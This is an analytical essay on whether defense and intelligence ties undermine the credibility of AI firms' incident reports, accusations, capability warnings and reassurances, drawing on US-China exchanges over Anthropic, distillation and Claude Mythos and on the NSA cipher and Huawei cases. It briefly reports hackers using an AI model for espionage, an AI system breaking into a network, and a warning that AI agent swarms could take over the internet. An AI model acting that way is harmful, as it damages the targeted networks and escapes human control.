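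Kydd also noticed that the best-informed people are often the hardest to believe. Haig could judge British intentions because he had spent years working with British officials, but that experience made him useless to Argentina as a mediator. Firms face the same trade-off between knowledge and credibility if military work teaches them more about how armed forces use AI.

### Which disclosures should suffer most

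If this reasoning is right, ties to defense and intelligence agencies should damage the credibility of a firm's reassurances and accusations the most, and that of its admissions of its own failures the least.

Reassurances are easy to doubt because a state usually wants its rival to believe them whether or not they are true. A rival that thinks American models are harmless, for example, may spend less on defending its networks. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, examined third parties who try to convince one side that the other is trustworthy. He found that a mediator who favors one side will generally fail, but that a wish to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias. This leaves some hope for a firm with a long record of accurate statements and modest government work, but little for a new defense supplier that is reassuring a rival for the first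 time.

Accusations are weakened in a similar way, because US officials have an interest in publicity about Chinese hacking and will now see Anthropic's threat reports before publication. The accused government, however, may already know whether the charge is true. If Chinese state hackers did use Claude, at least some people in Beijing knew it before Anthropic did. The loss of credibility therefore matters more in third countries and among Chinese officials who do not know what their own intelligence services are doing. A firm can limit the damage by publishing technical evidence that others can check. It would also be much more persuasive if it cleared a Chinese group of an attack or reported that an American agency had misused its model.

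When a firm reports that its own system broke into someone else's network, it invites lawsuits and investigations and embarrasses a government that relies on the same technology. Hardly any firm would invent such a story. Foreign readers can therefore believe the admission even if they think the firm takes orders from its government, and perhaps more readily in that case. But they should judge each claim in the document separately, because an admission may come with a reassurance, as in OpenAI's report on the Australian breach. Calling a break-in an accident is also a reassurance to a government that suspects an attack.

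Another limit of admissions is that, if readers trust a firm for making them, it can admit something small to make a larger reassurance more convincing. The admission will still be true, but readers would be wrong to trust the rest of the document because of it.

The effect of government ties on capability warnings is harder to predict, because the firm and the state may each have reasons both to exaggerate a danger and to hide it. A firm can lose its foreign customers by issuing a warning, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed, and in that respect the warning is an admission against the firm's interest. But a warning can also impress investors and military buyers. A state may want to hide a new capability to surprise an enemy, or it may want to advertise it. Brundage notes that militaries might see value in making an AI system look more threatening to deter an attack. Readers who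 do not know which motive is stronger cannot tell whether the danger is likely to be greater or smaller than the warning suggests.

A public warning may be easier to believe than one a diplomat delivers in private, because it reaches audiences with different interests. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can keep a speaker honest with the first. If a developer exaggerated its model's hacking ability to frighten Beijing, it would also frighten its banking customers and invite new rules at home. Publication is a weaker check on exaggeration if the home audience rewards it, for instance with a larger defense contract.

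### Writing, vetoing and choosing what to study

A state can shape a firm's disclosure by writing it, blocking parts of it, or influencing what the firm investigates. A foreign reader would have to correct for each differently.

If officials write a firm's disclosure, the firm's name adds no credibility, and a rival government should treat the document as a government statement. Officials would find this arrangement most useful for accusations, because a company's name can make a charge sound less political. It is also risky, because employees would know about it and could tell a journalist. There is no public evidence that US officials write AI firms' reports.

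A government's veto over a firm's disclosures is hard to detect because everything the firm publishes may be true. Readers can still believe the firm's admissions, but they can no longer infer much from a missing incident report, which could mean that nothing happened or that an official blocked it. Anthropic's promise to show officials its threat reports does not give them a veto.

The choice of what to study can mislead a reader even when a report contains no false statements and nothing has been cut from it. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is safe, and will approve it only if that chance reaches 50%. The developer's home state wants the approval, so it helps choose a test that every safe model passes, but that three out of seven unsafe models also pass. The model has a 60% chance of passing, and a pass raises the foreign government's estimate to 50%,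 which is enough for approval. Without the test, the foreign government would not have approved the model. The numbers come from a courtroom example that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, in which a prosecutor chooses what to investigate.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assumed that the sender commits to revealing the result, whatever it is. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) drops that assumption. The sender runs tests in private, without the receiver knowing how many, and then discloses whichever true results it likes. The sender can still do as well as in the original theory if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response that the sender likes no better than the ones it hopes for. In the example above, the foreign government could refuse approval when it sees no result. This would force the developer to show a result, but the developer could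 still choose a flattering test.

This last kind of influence fits what outsiders know about American firms better than the other two do. Even if nobody gave an improper order, the firms' risk forecasts for the Pentagon and Anthropic's joint research with the government could produce excellent work on the questions that interest US agencies and very little on, say, how American military systems fail. A foreign reader could reduce the problem by asking a firm for the full list of tests it ran or by proposing additional tests.

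### Would a rival assume state control anyway?

A serious objection is that Beijing may already assume every American firm obeys Washington when it matters, and Washington may assume Chinese firms obey Beijing. If so, a new military contract would hardly change an AI firm's credibility abroad, and turning one down would not improve it.

Political psychology gives the objection some support. Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), argued that governments tend to see other states as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Officials know how much bargaining and confusion lies behind their own policies, but they see only the results of another country's. When the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, both countries' agents there behaved provocatively, and each government tended to assume that the other's agents were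 carrying out official policy. A rival government could easily make the same mistake about a company with a large defense contract.

Jervis also thought that people's experience of their own political system influences what they expect of others. A Chinese official who has spent a career under laws that require companies to assist the intelligence services may find it hard to believe that an American company could refuse the defense secretary and stay in business. American officials may make the opposite mistake and expect a Chinese firm that disagrees with its government to say so in public.

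New information doesn't sway a reader who is already completely certain. In Kydd's model of mediation, a party with extreme beliefs about its opponent acts the same way whatever the mediator tells it. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar problem. If listeners ignore everything a speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, which gives listeners a good reason to keep ignoring the speaker. They consider this outcome absurd between people who share a language and some interests, but it is less absurd between two hostile states.

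The objection holds only if the rival is certain that the firm follows its government's wishes, and Jervis described only a tendency. An analyst who thinks a firm probably follows those wishes can still become more or less confident of it. The analyst may also trust the firm on some subjects, such as chemical-weapons tests, while doubting it on others, such as hacking. A contract can matter even if the state could already legally compel the firm, because it gives officials more occasions to pressure the firm and gives the firm more secrets to keep.

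Visible refusals are informative for the same reason. The dispute with the Pentagon did Anthropic serious harm, and a firm that always obeyed would have avoided it. A skeptic who thinks the dispute was staged has to explain why Washington would take part in an expensive court case that exposed its own internal memos. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, suggests more broadly that mediators from democracies have more to lose by deceiving people, because the media at home are more likely to expose them. American AI firms work under similar scrutiny, though it is weakest where their work is classified.

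The objection also applies mainly to rivals. Officials in Brazil or India may not have made up their minds about American or Chinese firms, so new contracts and public refusals could influence them more. I think the objection is probably strongest for Beijing's view of American reassurances about military hacking, since suspicion there was high before any of the 2025 contracts. It is probably weakest for third countries deciding whose safety reports to trust.

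Evidence could settle some of this, but much of the obvious evidence fits more than one explanation. Jervis warned that people often take a fact as proof of their theory when it fits a competing theory equally well. In 1940, British and Norwegian officials detected German ships heading toward Norway and took this as confirmation that the ships were trying to break out into the Atlantic. The course was also consistent with an invasion of Norway, which followed. An angry Chinese denial of an American firm's accusation is similarly ambiguous. Beijing might issue it because it assumes that Washington controls the firm, because the firm has a Pentagon contract, or because the accusation is true.

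A government that assumed total state control of firms should also find admissions easier to believe than reassurances, so a finding that rivals believe incident reports more would not settle the question. A better test would compare how foreign governments treat the same kind of statement from one firm before and after it signs a military contract. Another would compare how a rival treats two firms from the same country, one of which has publicly refused its government. If the objection is right, the rival should treat both firms alike.

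Researchers would also need to look at what governments do, and choose carefully which actions to treat as evidence that a government believed a firm. Installing a software patch after a firm's warning is weak evidence, because patching takes little effort and a cautious official would do it even if they doubted the warning. Relaxing a defense after a firm's reassurance would be much stronger evidence, because the government would suffer if the firm had lied.

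## How have Beijing and Washington responded to disclosures by each other's AI firms?

Governments seldom explain why they believe or doubt a foreign company. The record from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of press-conference answers, state-media commentary, anonymous briefings to reporters and a few official actions. Much of it concerns Anthropic, so it may not show how Beijing treats other American developers.

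### Accusations

On 14 November 2025, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry about Anthropic's claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. According to the ministry's transcript, spokesperson Lin Jian said he was "not familiar with the specifics" but called such accusations groundless. He added that China opposes hacking and rejects "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025).

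Lin did not mention Anthropic's work for American defense and intelligence agencies, although that would have been an easy way to discredit the company. He criticized its evidence instead, which was reasonable. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), Anthropic had not explained how it noticed the attack or identified the hackers, and had not named the 30 organizations it said were targeted. "Groundless" goes too far, since Anthropic may have had good evidence that it kept private, but even a neutral government could not have checked the attribution from what the company published.

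Lin's reply closely resembles the Chinese foreign ministry's replies to hacking charges from governments in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) and in Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

| Published | Accuser | Accusation | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Spain's intelligence center and other agencies | State-sponsored hackers targeted networks worldwide | China opposes hacking, and also opposes politically motivated disinformation |
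| November 2025 | Anthropic | A state-sponsored group used Claude for espionage | China opposes hacking, and rejects groundless accusations and smears |
| August 2026 | US Department of Justice | State-sponsored hackers used two platforms against US critical infrastructure | China opposes hacking, the statement lacks evidence, and the United States is the worse offender |

Lin responded most harshly to the Justice Department, calling the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire" and accusing the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center.

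Beijing may give firms and governments the same answer because it sees no difference between them. A simpler explanation is that its spokespeople use a standard denial for all hacking charges. Either way, the reply to Anthropic is poor evidence that government ties damaged the company's credibility, because Beijing would probably have given the same reply to a firm without such ties.

In 2026 the main dispute was over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. Alibaba had not responded by the end of August, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). OpenAI made similar accusations against Chinese developers.

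On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the case. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that they named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The agencies said Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, partly by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. They said the developers had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness".

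The American developers hold the account records, so the agencies presumably relied on the companies for at least part of the evidence. A Chinese reader would find it hard to separate the companies' accusation from the government's.

The next day, Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said she had not read the specific reports, but she credited China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). In a longer response that day, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson called the charges groundless and without legal basis, but also defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures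 if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

The two answers were somewhat at odds, since Mao implied that Chinese firms had succeeded by their own efforts, while the Commerce Ministry mostly disputed whether distillation is wrong. The ministry did not confirm that any Chinese company had distilled an American model, but it came closer to conceding the facts than Chinese officials do when accused of hacking. Its spokesperson also alleged a double standard, pointing out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Beijing was evidently willing to rely on American firms' statements when they helped its case.

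### An admission that Beijing accepted

Foreign readers should find a firm's admissions easier to believe than its other statements, and an episode from July 2026 fits that prediction. Around the start of the month, Anthropic confirmed that it had hidden code in Claude Code, its programming tool, to track where users were, and said it wanted to stop illicit distillation. On 8 July, a vulnerability database managed by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology carried a warning that the tool posed "a serious threat" because it could send sensitive data abroad without the user's consent, as Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*.

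The Chinese officials disputed the purpose of the code, but not what Anthropic had admitted. They called it a "backdoor", while the company described it as a defense against theft. They also told users they could upgrade to a newer version instead of removing the product, which suggests they accepted that Anthropic had taken the code out. They may have inspected the software themselves, which would explain how they could list the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. If so, Anthropic's word mattered less than outsiders' ability to examine the program.

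Anthropic replied that nobody in China was supposed to be using Claude Code in the first place.

Anthropic gained little from being believed. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, used the ministry's warning in a long attack on the company. It asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had come to stand for surveillance and hegemony (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026). Other developers deciding whether to disclose something embarrassing can see that Beijing may accept the disclosure as true and then treat it as proof of bad character.

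### Capability warnings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and would not be released to the general public. Under a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited version to Apple, Google, Microsoft and several other American organizations for defensive work, but not to any Chinese company.

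Few Chinese observers loudly doubted these claims, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions with commentary. Claude's nicknames in China include "anti-China AI", a reference to Amodei's politics, but Chinese programmers like the company's products, and the technology press covered Mythos with what ChinaTalk describes as slightly grudging esteem.

Chinese writers were more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, joked that a company that can find everyone's vulnerabilities doesn't need to sell its model, since "collecting protection money makes money too". The technology blogger Cyber Zen Heart attributed the decision to restrict Mythos to both real caution and a wish for pricing power. None of the writers ChinaTalk quotes suggests that Washington told Anthropic what to say. Some outlets sympathized with the company,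 especially after its fight with the Pentagon. This is modest evidence that foreigners notice when a firm refuses its government.

Chinese specialists could also check part of the warning, because Mythos had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an open-source program for handling audio and video whose code anyone can read. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, they could not check everything, because most of the flaws remained unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. An anonymous Chinese security researcher said that *if* everything in Anthropic's technical post was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. The researcher later called this hyperbole, but thought it sensible to let large companies audit their systems first.

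China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC treated Mythos as a real threat and objected mainly to China's exclusion from Project Glasswing. Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the same open-source software as everyone else. Companies in the project could learn of a flaw and fix it, while Chinese vendors had to find the same flaw on their own, leaving their customers exposed for longer. The analysts would have had little reason to object if they had thought the warning was empty.

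Trade commentary does not show what the Chinese state believes. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said in May that outsiders did not yet know how the Communist Party viewed Mythos. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he reports hearing that some officials saw it as another familiar cyber problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk.

Two later reports suggest that at least some officials took the warning seriously. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarizes a May New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore in April, and that the company refused. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were increasingly worried that Mythos could be used against their country, and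 that they also asked why Anthropic denied China the model for ordinary purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* adds that officials were drafting possible responses, including sanctions and a restricted-entity listing for American AI firms, in case Washington acted first.

The request for access is better evidence of belief than an editorial, since asking a hawkish American company for help and being refused is embarrassing. But a skeptic who wanted to test the claims would also have asked for access. Bloomberg's account of private anxiety relies on anonymous sources, who may have wanted Americans to hear it before the September summit. Still, that anxiety contrasts with China's public promotion of cheap, open AI, and officials usually gain little from appearing frightened.

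None of this required much trust in Anthropic, because Chinese officials could judge the danger for themselves from how other governments behaved. Washington's decision in June to restrict foreign access to the company's models was a sign that the danger was real. By early May, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had already asked operators of critical infrastructure to reassess their defenses, Geopolitechs reports.

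Anthropic's broader forecasts were received less favorably. On 4 June it warned in a report that AI systems might be able to design their own successors within two years, and called on leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

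Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University then analyzed a policy essay that Amodei published on 11 June. In the university's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they argue that mandatory testing would burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, which already pays for such tests. They also read the essay as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. Their best evidence is Amodei's proposal to ban only the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. They reason that a ban meant to protect human safety in general would also cover use abroad.

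On 12 September Amodei published another essay, warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He called for a global slowdown that included China and argued for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither quoted response addresses the forecast about AI agents. Amodei made that warning easy for Beijing to ignore by putting it in the same essay as a plan to contain China.

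### Reassurances

When a firm promises that its models will not do something, foreign readers have to ask whether it can keep that promise if its own government objects. Chinese commentators raised this question during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026), an analysis of social media and of official and semi-official outlets. Many enjoyed seeing Anthropic, which had warned Washington about China, become a national-security risk itself.

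Their more serious argument was that American AI firms had brought this on themselves by telling Washington that their technology was vital to national security, which strengthened the state's claim to control it. Several commentators argued that companies can choose whether to join a defense program but cannot dictate how a military uses what it buys. Some saw further proof in Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause training whenever a model's capabilities crossed certain danger thresholds.

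On this view, Anthropic may be entirely sincere about its limits and still be unable to enforce them. Washington has long made the same argument about Chinese firms, citing China's National Intelligence Law, and Chinese writers now apply it to American ones. The Atlantic Council notes that Beijing gains from making American governance look chaotic and American military AI look dangerous. But it is still fair to ask how far to trust a system that a government can commandeer.

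Chinese officials came closest to linking military work with distrust in March 2026. A reporter asked about news that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated tools to search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered that Washington asks big technology companies "to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). A week later, when asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of companies' AI, a defense ministry spokesperson said people must keep control of all weapons that use AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

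Both spokespeople criticized Washington, and neither called any company's safety report false. But someone who believes that American AI firms help the Pentagon map China's power grid will not be much reassured by a system card about a model's hacking safeguards, because those safeguards may apply only to the public.

In March Beijing's official complaint was that Washington directs its technology companies too much, but by August this had changed to Washington supervising them too little. Yuyuan Tantian, which often signals official thinking, wrote that before any substantive talks, Washington would have to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also accused the US government of having "repeatedly retreated" from guarding security boundaries around AI, Bloomberg reported.

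A critic could hold both views, since a state can push firms into military work while neglecting public safety. But each argument was also convenient when it was made, and Beijing did not treat the August condition as binding. Less than four weeks later, it agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel, and the summit's published results do not mention the required proof.

### How Washington treats Chinese firms' statements

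US agencies can test downloadable Chinese models instead of relying on the developer's claims. Geopolitechs reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models.

That result could also serve as government messaging, since Washington likes to say it is ahead. But the private research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, so the official figure does not look skewed. Other measures make the gap seem much smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, the top American model scored 79.2% and the top Chinese model 78.8%. American models kept a clearer lead on harder, expert-level tasks. A government could give foreigners a very different impression of the gap by choosing a different test, even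 if it reported every score accurately.

When Chinese firms announce strong results, American officials tend to question how their models gained those abilities. After Moonshot AI released a system that reportedly rivaled the best American ones, Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, The Next Web reported in August. On the day of the distillation advisory, he said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models, according to ABC News. This argument lets Washington treat a Chinese model as a serious competitor while giving its developer little credit for it.

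Chinese firms have offered fewer reassurances about extreme risks, so Washington has had fewer to judge. Sheehan says that testing for such risks at Chinese laboratories is nowhere near the American level. He attributes the gap to regulation. Chinese firms must already comply with many government rules and add little voluntary testing, while American firms have faced few rules and put more effort into their own tests. If he is right, the shortage of published safety tests is weak evidence that Chinese developers have something to hide.

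American officials also tend to assume that the Chinese state is behind what Chinese organizations do. They told The New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the think tank's request for Mythos, and the request alarmed White House officials. The distillation advisory's phrase about "government awareness" is a more cautious statement of a similar suspicion. Both judgments may be correct, but the news accounts give no evidence for either, and governments often overestimate how much of what their rivals do is centrally directed.

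There is some evidence that Chinese laboratories and their government want different things. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China, told ChinaTalk that the laboratories want to buy Nvidia chips but Chinese regulators forbid it. Anthropic has argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos, the Communist Party would have had access first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sees some validity in this argument, because Chinese rules require companies to report certain software vulnerabilities to the state. But in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* he cites research finding that it is unclear whom the rules cover, and that Chinese researchers still contribute to vulnerability disclosures.

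Beijing makes it harder to see Chinese firms as independent by speaking for them. The four companies that ABC News listed from the September advisory did not immediately respond to reporters, and two ministries answered publicly instead. In August the foreign ministry had assured foreigners that Chinese technology firms "strictly abide by local laws" when operating overseas, according to Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026). That assurance will not persuade American officials who already suspect that the firms answer to the state.

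Joint testing could give both governments stronger evidence than each other's assurances, but it also raises new suspicions. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations would let American intelligence collect information about Chinese developers and their government customers. They would probably refuse to let Americans inspect a model's internal workings, but a promise would be hard to verify without such an inspection.

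### Contracts, advocacy, access or nationality?

Chinese officials may distrust an American AI firm simply because it is American, which is consistent with the similar answers they gave to Anthropic, the Justice Department and European intelligence agencies. But nationality does not explain why Yuyuan Tantian singled out Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google are also American.

Anthropic's advocacy explains that better. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper urging Washington to do more to hold back Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the company for not calling for dialogue. The Next Web describes Anthropic as the most hawkish American lab on China, and Amodei once compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

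Some Americans are also skeptical of the advocacy. Ding called the May paper dogma, partly because it assumes that militaries can field a model's new abilities within weeks. In his own research, he found that electricity took decades to change how militaries worked. Ding concedes that AI may well spread faster, but his criticism shows that readers can doubt Anthropic's claims about China without taking Beijing's side.

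China's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic is also evidence against military contracts as the main cause of Chinese distrust. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to work on classified military networks, and the Pentagon cut off Anthropic for refusing its terms. If contracts were the main cause, Chinese criticism should have shifted toward OpenAI. Instead, Anthropic faced a ministry's security warning in July, an attack from a state-linked account in August and a foreign ministry rebuke in September.

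The comparison is rough, because Anthropic also makes the model that worries Chinese officials most. Its break with the national-security agencies was also incomplete, since the NSA reportedly began using Mythos in April. Nor does public hostility necessarily mean disbelief, as Chinese commentators who disliked Anthropic's politics mostly accepted what it said about Mythos.

Lack of access is a separate grievance for China. Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing US national security, and later withheld Mythos from China altogether. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that an obvious question for Beijing is what safety cooperation could look like while Washington restricts its access to advanced computing. Exclusion also makes a firm's statements harder to check. A Chinese specialist who cannot lawfully use Mythos has to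 judge Anthropic's reassurances about it without testing the model, and would have to do so even if the company had never worked for the Pentagon.

Contracts probably still matter for some subjects. Mao's remarks in March show that Chinese officials notice when the Pentagon recruits AI companies. Mao was responding to reports about offensive cyber tools, a subject on which reassurances from those companies would be hardest to believe. But none of the official replies or commentaries separates the effect of a contract from the other causes. The hacking accusation of November 2025 doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison, because American agencies were already using Claude by then.

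A better test would need a developer that took on defense work without changing its position on China or its treatment of Chinese customers. Anthropic doesn't fit, because Amodei defends both its military work and the limits on chip sales as ways for democracies to stay ahead of autocratic rivals. A Chinese reader therefore has little reason to separate the two.

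## What happened when earlier sources of technical information were tied to a state?

There is too little evidence about AI firms to separate the effect of their government ties from other causes of distrust. Disputes over encryption, phone networks, antivirus software, weapons inspections and satellites have run longer, and some have ended.

The cases below were chosen because they resemble the position of AI firms. They are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often a state tie ruins a source's credibility. The Huawei and Kaspersky cases involve products as well as statements, and a government may believe what a company tells it and still refuse to use its products.

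### Ciphers from an intelligence agency

In June 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for protecting data on small, cheap devices. That same month newspapers began printing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents included a budget request to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", according to a Reuters report quoted by Schneier (2017) in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms*. Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted as a standard, soon came under suspicion. Whoever chose two of its constants could have kept secret how they were related, used that knowledge to predict the generator's output, and read messages that relied on it.

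In October 2014 a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took up a proposal to add Simon and Speck, two ciphers designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA), to its list of approved ciphers. Of the four countries that answered the first call for comments, the United States and Russia supported the proposal, while Germany and Norway, both American allies, opposed it. Suspicion of the NSA did not follow military alliances.

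A cipher is much easier to check than an AI firm's incident report, because the whole design is public. Academics attacked the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers for years and reported no back door. But this doesn't prove that the NSA knows no better attacks, and it employs many people to find them. At a 2017 meeting in Berlin, experts asked whether the agency had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of others. Its representatives refused to answer either question.

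The NSA was also slow to explain its design. Designers normally publish their reasoning and their own security analysis with a new cipher, which ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* calls practically mandatory. The NSA published a rationale only in 2017, and its security section mostly cited outsiders' work.

A cipher repeats a scrambling step many times, and its safety margin is the share of these rounds that known attacks cannot reach. In that document, the NSA said its ciphers' margins averaged around 30% and were never below 25%. One version of Simon has 68 rounds. By the NSA's figures, the simplest attack covered 37 of them, and a known effect might extend that by 50%, to about 56. Attackers can usually add a round at each end, which leaves a margin of only about 15%. After experts objected, the NSA changed the 50% to 25%, which raised the margin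 to about 29%. The agency said 50% had been a deliberate overestimate, and it may have been, but outsiders could not see the internal analysis behind either figure.

The project never won secure support. In the first formal ballot, 15 countries approved the ciphers, 8 disapproved and 26 abstained, just short of the required two-thirds majority, which excluded abstentions. A second ballot passed by 15 to 7, but the objections continued and a third fell short. In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained.

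The NSA's reputation was one reason the committee rejected the ciphers. A dozen current and former delegates told Reuters that the Snowden documents and the presence of NSA officials had made a number of them suspicious of the American delegation, as iTnews reported in *NSA backs down in encryption row*. But the committee might also have rejected a university team that refused to explain its work. The committee said the cancellation was not a judgment on the ciphers' security. Bruce Schneier, a prominent cryptographer and critic of NSA surveillance, wrote in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018) that he doubted they had back doors. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, told Tech Monitor that they were good ciphers that had undergone years of internal and academic analysis. Much of the detail about the closed meetings comes from experts who opposed the ciphers, and the NSA's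 editors might describe their own conduct more favorably.

However, the missing explanation is hard to separate from the state tie. A university team could list every attack it knew, but an intelligence agency might have to keep quiet even if its cipher were sound, because it can also use those attacks itself.

Some standards still accepted the ciphers Simon and Speck despite their tie to the NSA. According to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published standards in November 2018 for using both in radio identification tags. The ISO/IEC standard for Simon was confirmed in 2024. A different committee, which specializes in identification technology rather than cryptography, handled these standards.

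### Huawei's code under British inspection

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, let a foreign government inspect its products much more closely than most AI firms would allow. In November 2010 it opened a center in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the equipment it sold to British phone and internet operators. Huawei owned the center, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work. The staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. From 2014 the head of the NCSC chaired a board that oversaw the center, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

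A company could show inspectors clean source code and then ship different software, so the center's staff checked whether the code they had read produced exactly the software running in British networks. By the end of 2019 they had confirmed a match for eight product builds, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

Closer inspection made Britain less confident. In its *2016 Annual Report* the board concluded that any risks to national security from Huawei's role had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it could give "only limited assurance" of that. In 2019 the inspectors found five versions of one 5G base station across four operators, which multiplied their work. They also found critical flaws in equipment for home and office connections. Huawei's fixes introduced another major problem, and the NCSC told it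 to rewrite the code completely.

Yet the NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, which any attacker could exploit, and not to interference by the Chinese state. A British intelligence body had little reason to make excuses for Beijing, so this finding is far more credible than the same statement from Huawei would be. It covers only the defects that the inspectors found, not what Beijing might order the company to do in a crisis.

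In January 2020 the British government judged that it could manage the risk from Huawei by keeping the company out of the sensitive core of the 5G network and capping its share of the rest at 35%. In July it reversed itself, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordering operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It gave new American sanctions as the reason in its press release, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

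On 15 May the United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology anywhere in the world. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips or build chips with untested tools, and doubted that inspectors could gain confidence in the result. American sanctions also covered Huawei's British subsidiary, which included the Banbury inspection center, so Huawei could no longer lawfully send the center some of the designs and software it needed to examine. The United States had thus prevented an ally from fully checking a Chinese company's products, and the loss of those checks became one of the reasons for the ban.

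Many people thought the technical argument for Britain's ban on Huawei was a cover for American pressure. According to an Observer story reprinted by the Taipei Times (2020), British officials privately told Huawei that "geopolitical" reasons had played a part, and gave it the impression that they might revisit the ban if Trump lost the next election. Bloomberg reported that Trump said he had personally intervened, and an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations called the ban an important win for the White House.

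Later events fit both explanations. By the end of 2020 Britain had moved the center into a separate company, and the center could continue its work. The board's 2021 annual report describes steady progress on individual faults but no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering. The ban stayed, which looks political, but the problem of the redesigned chips also remained. Britain also gave fiber broadband operators up to two more years to buy from Huawei, because dropping it at once would have left them with one large supplier. The government was evidently willing to accept some risk from Huawei when the alternative was worse.

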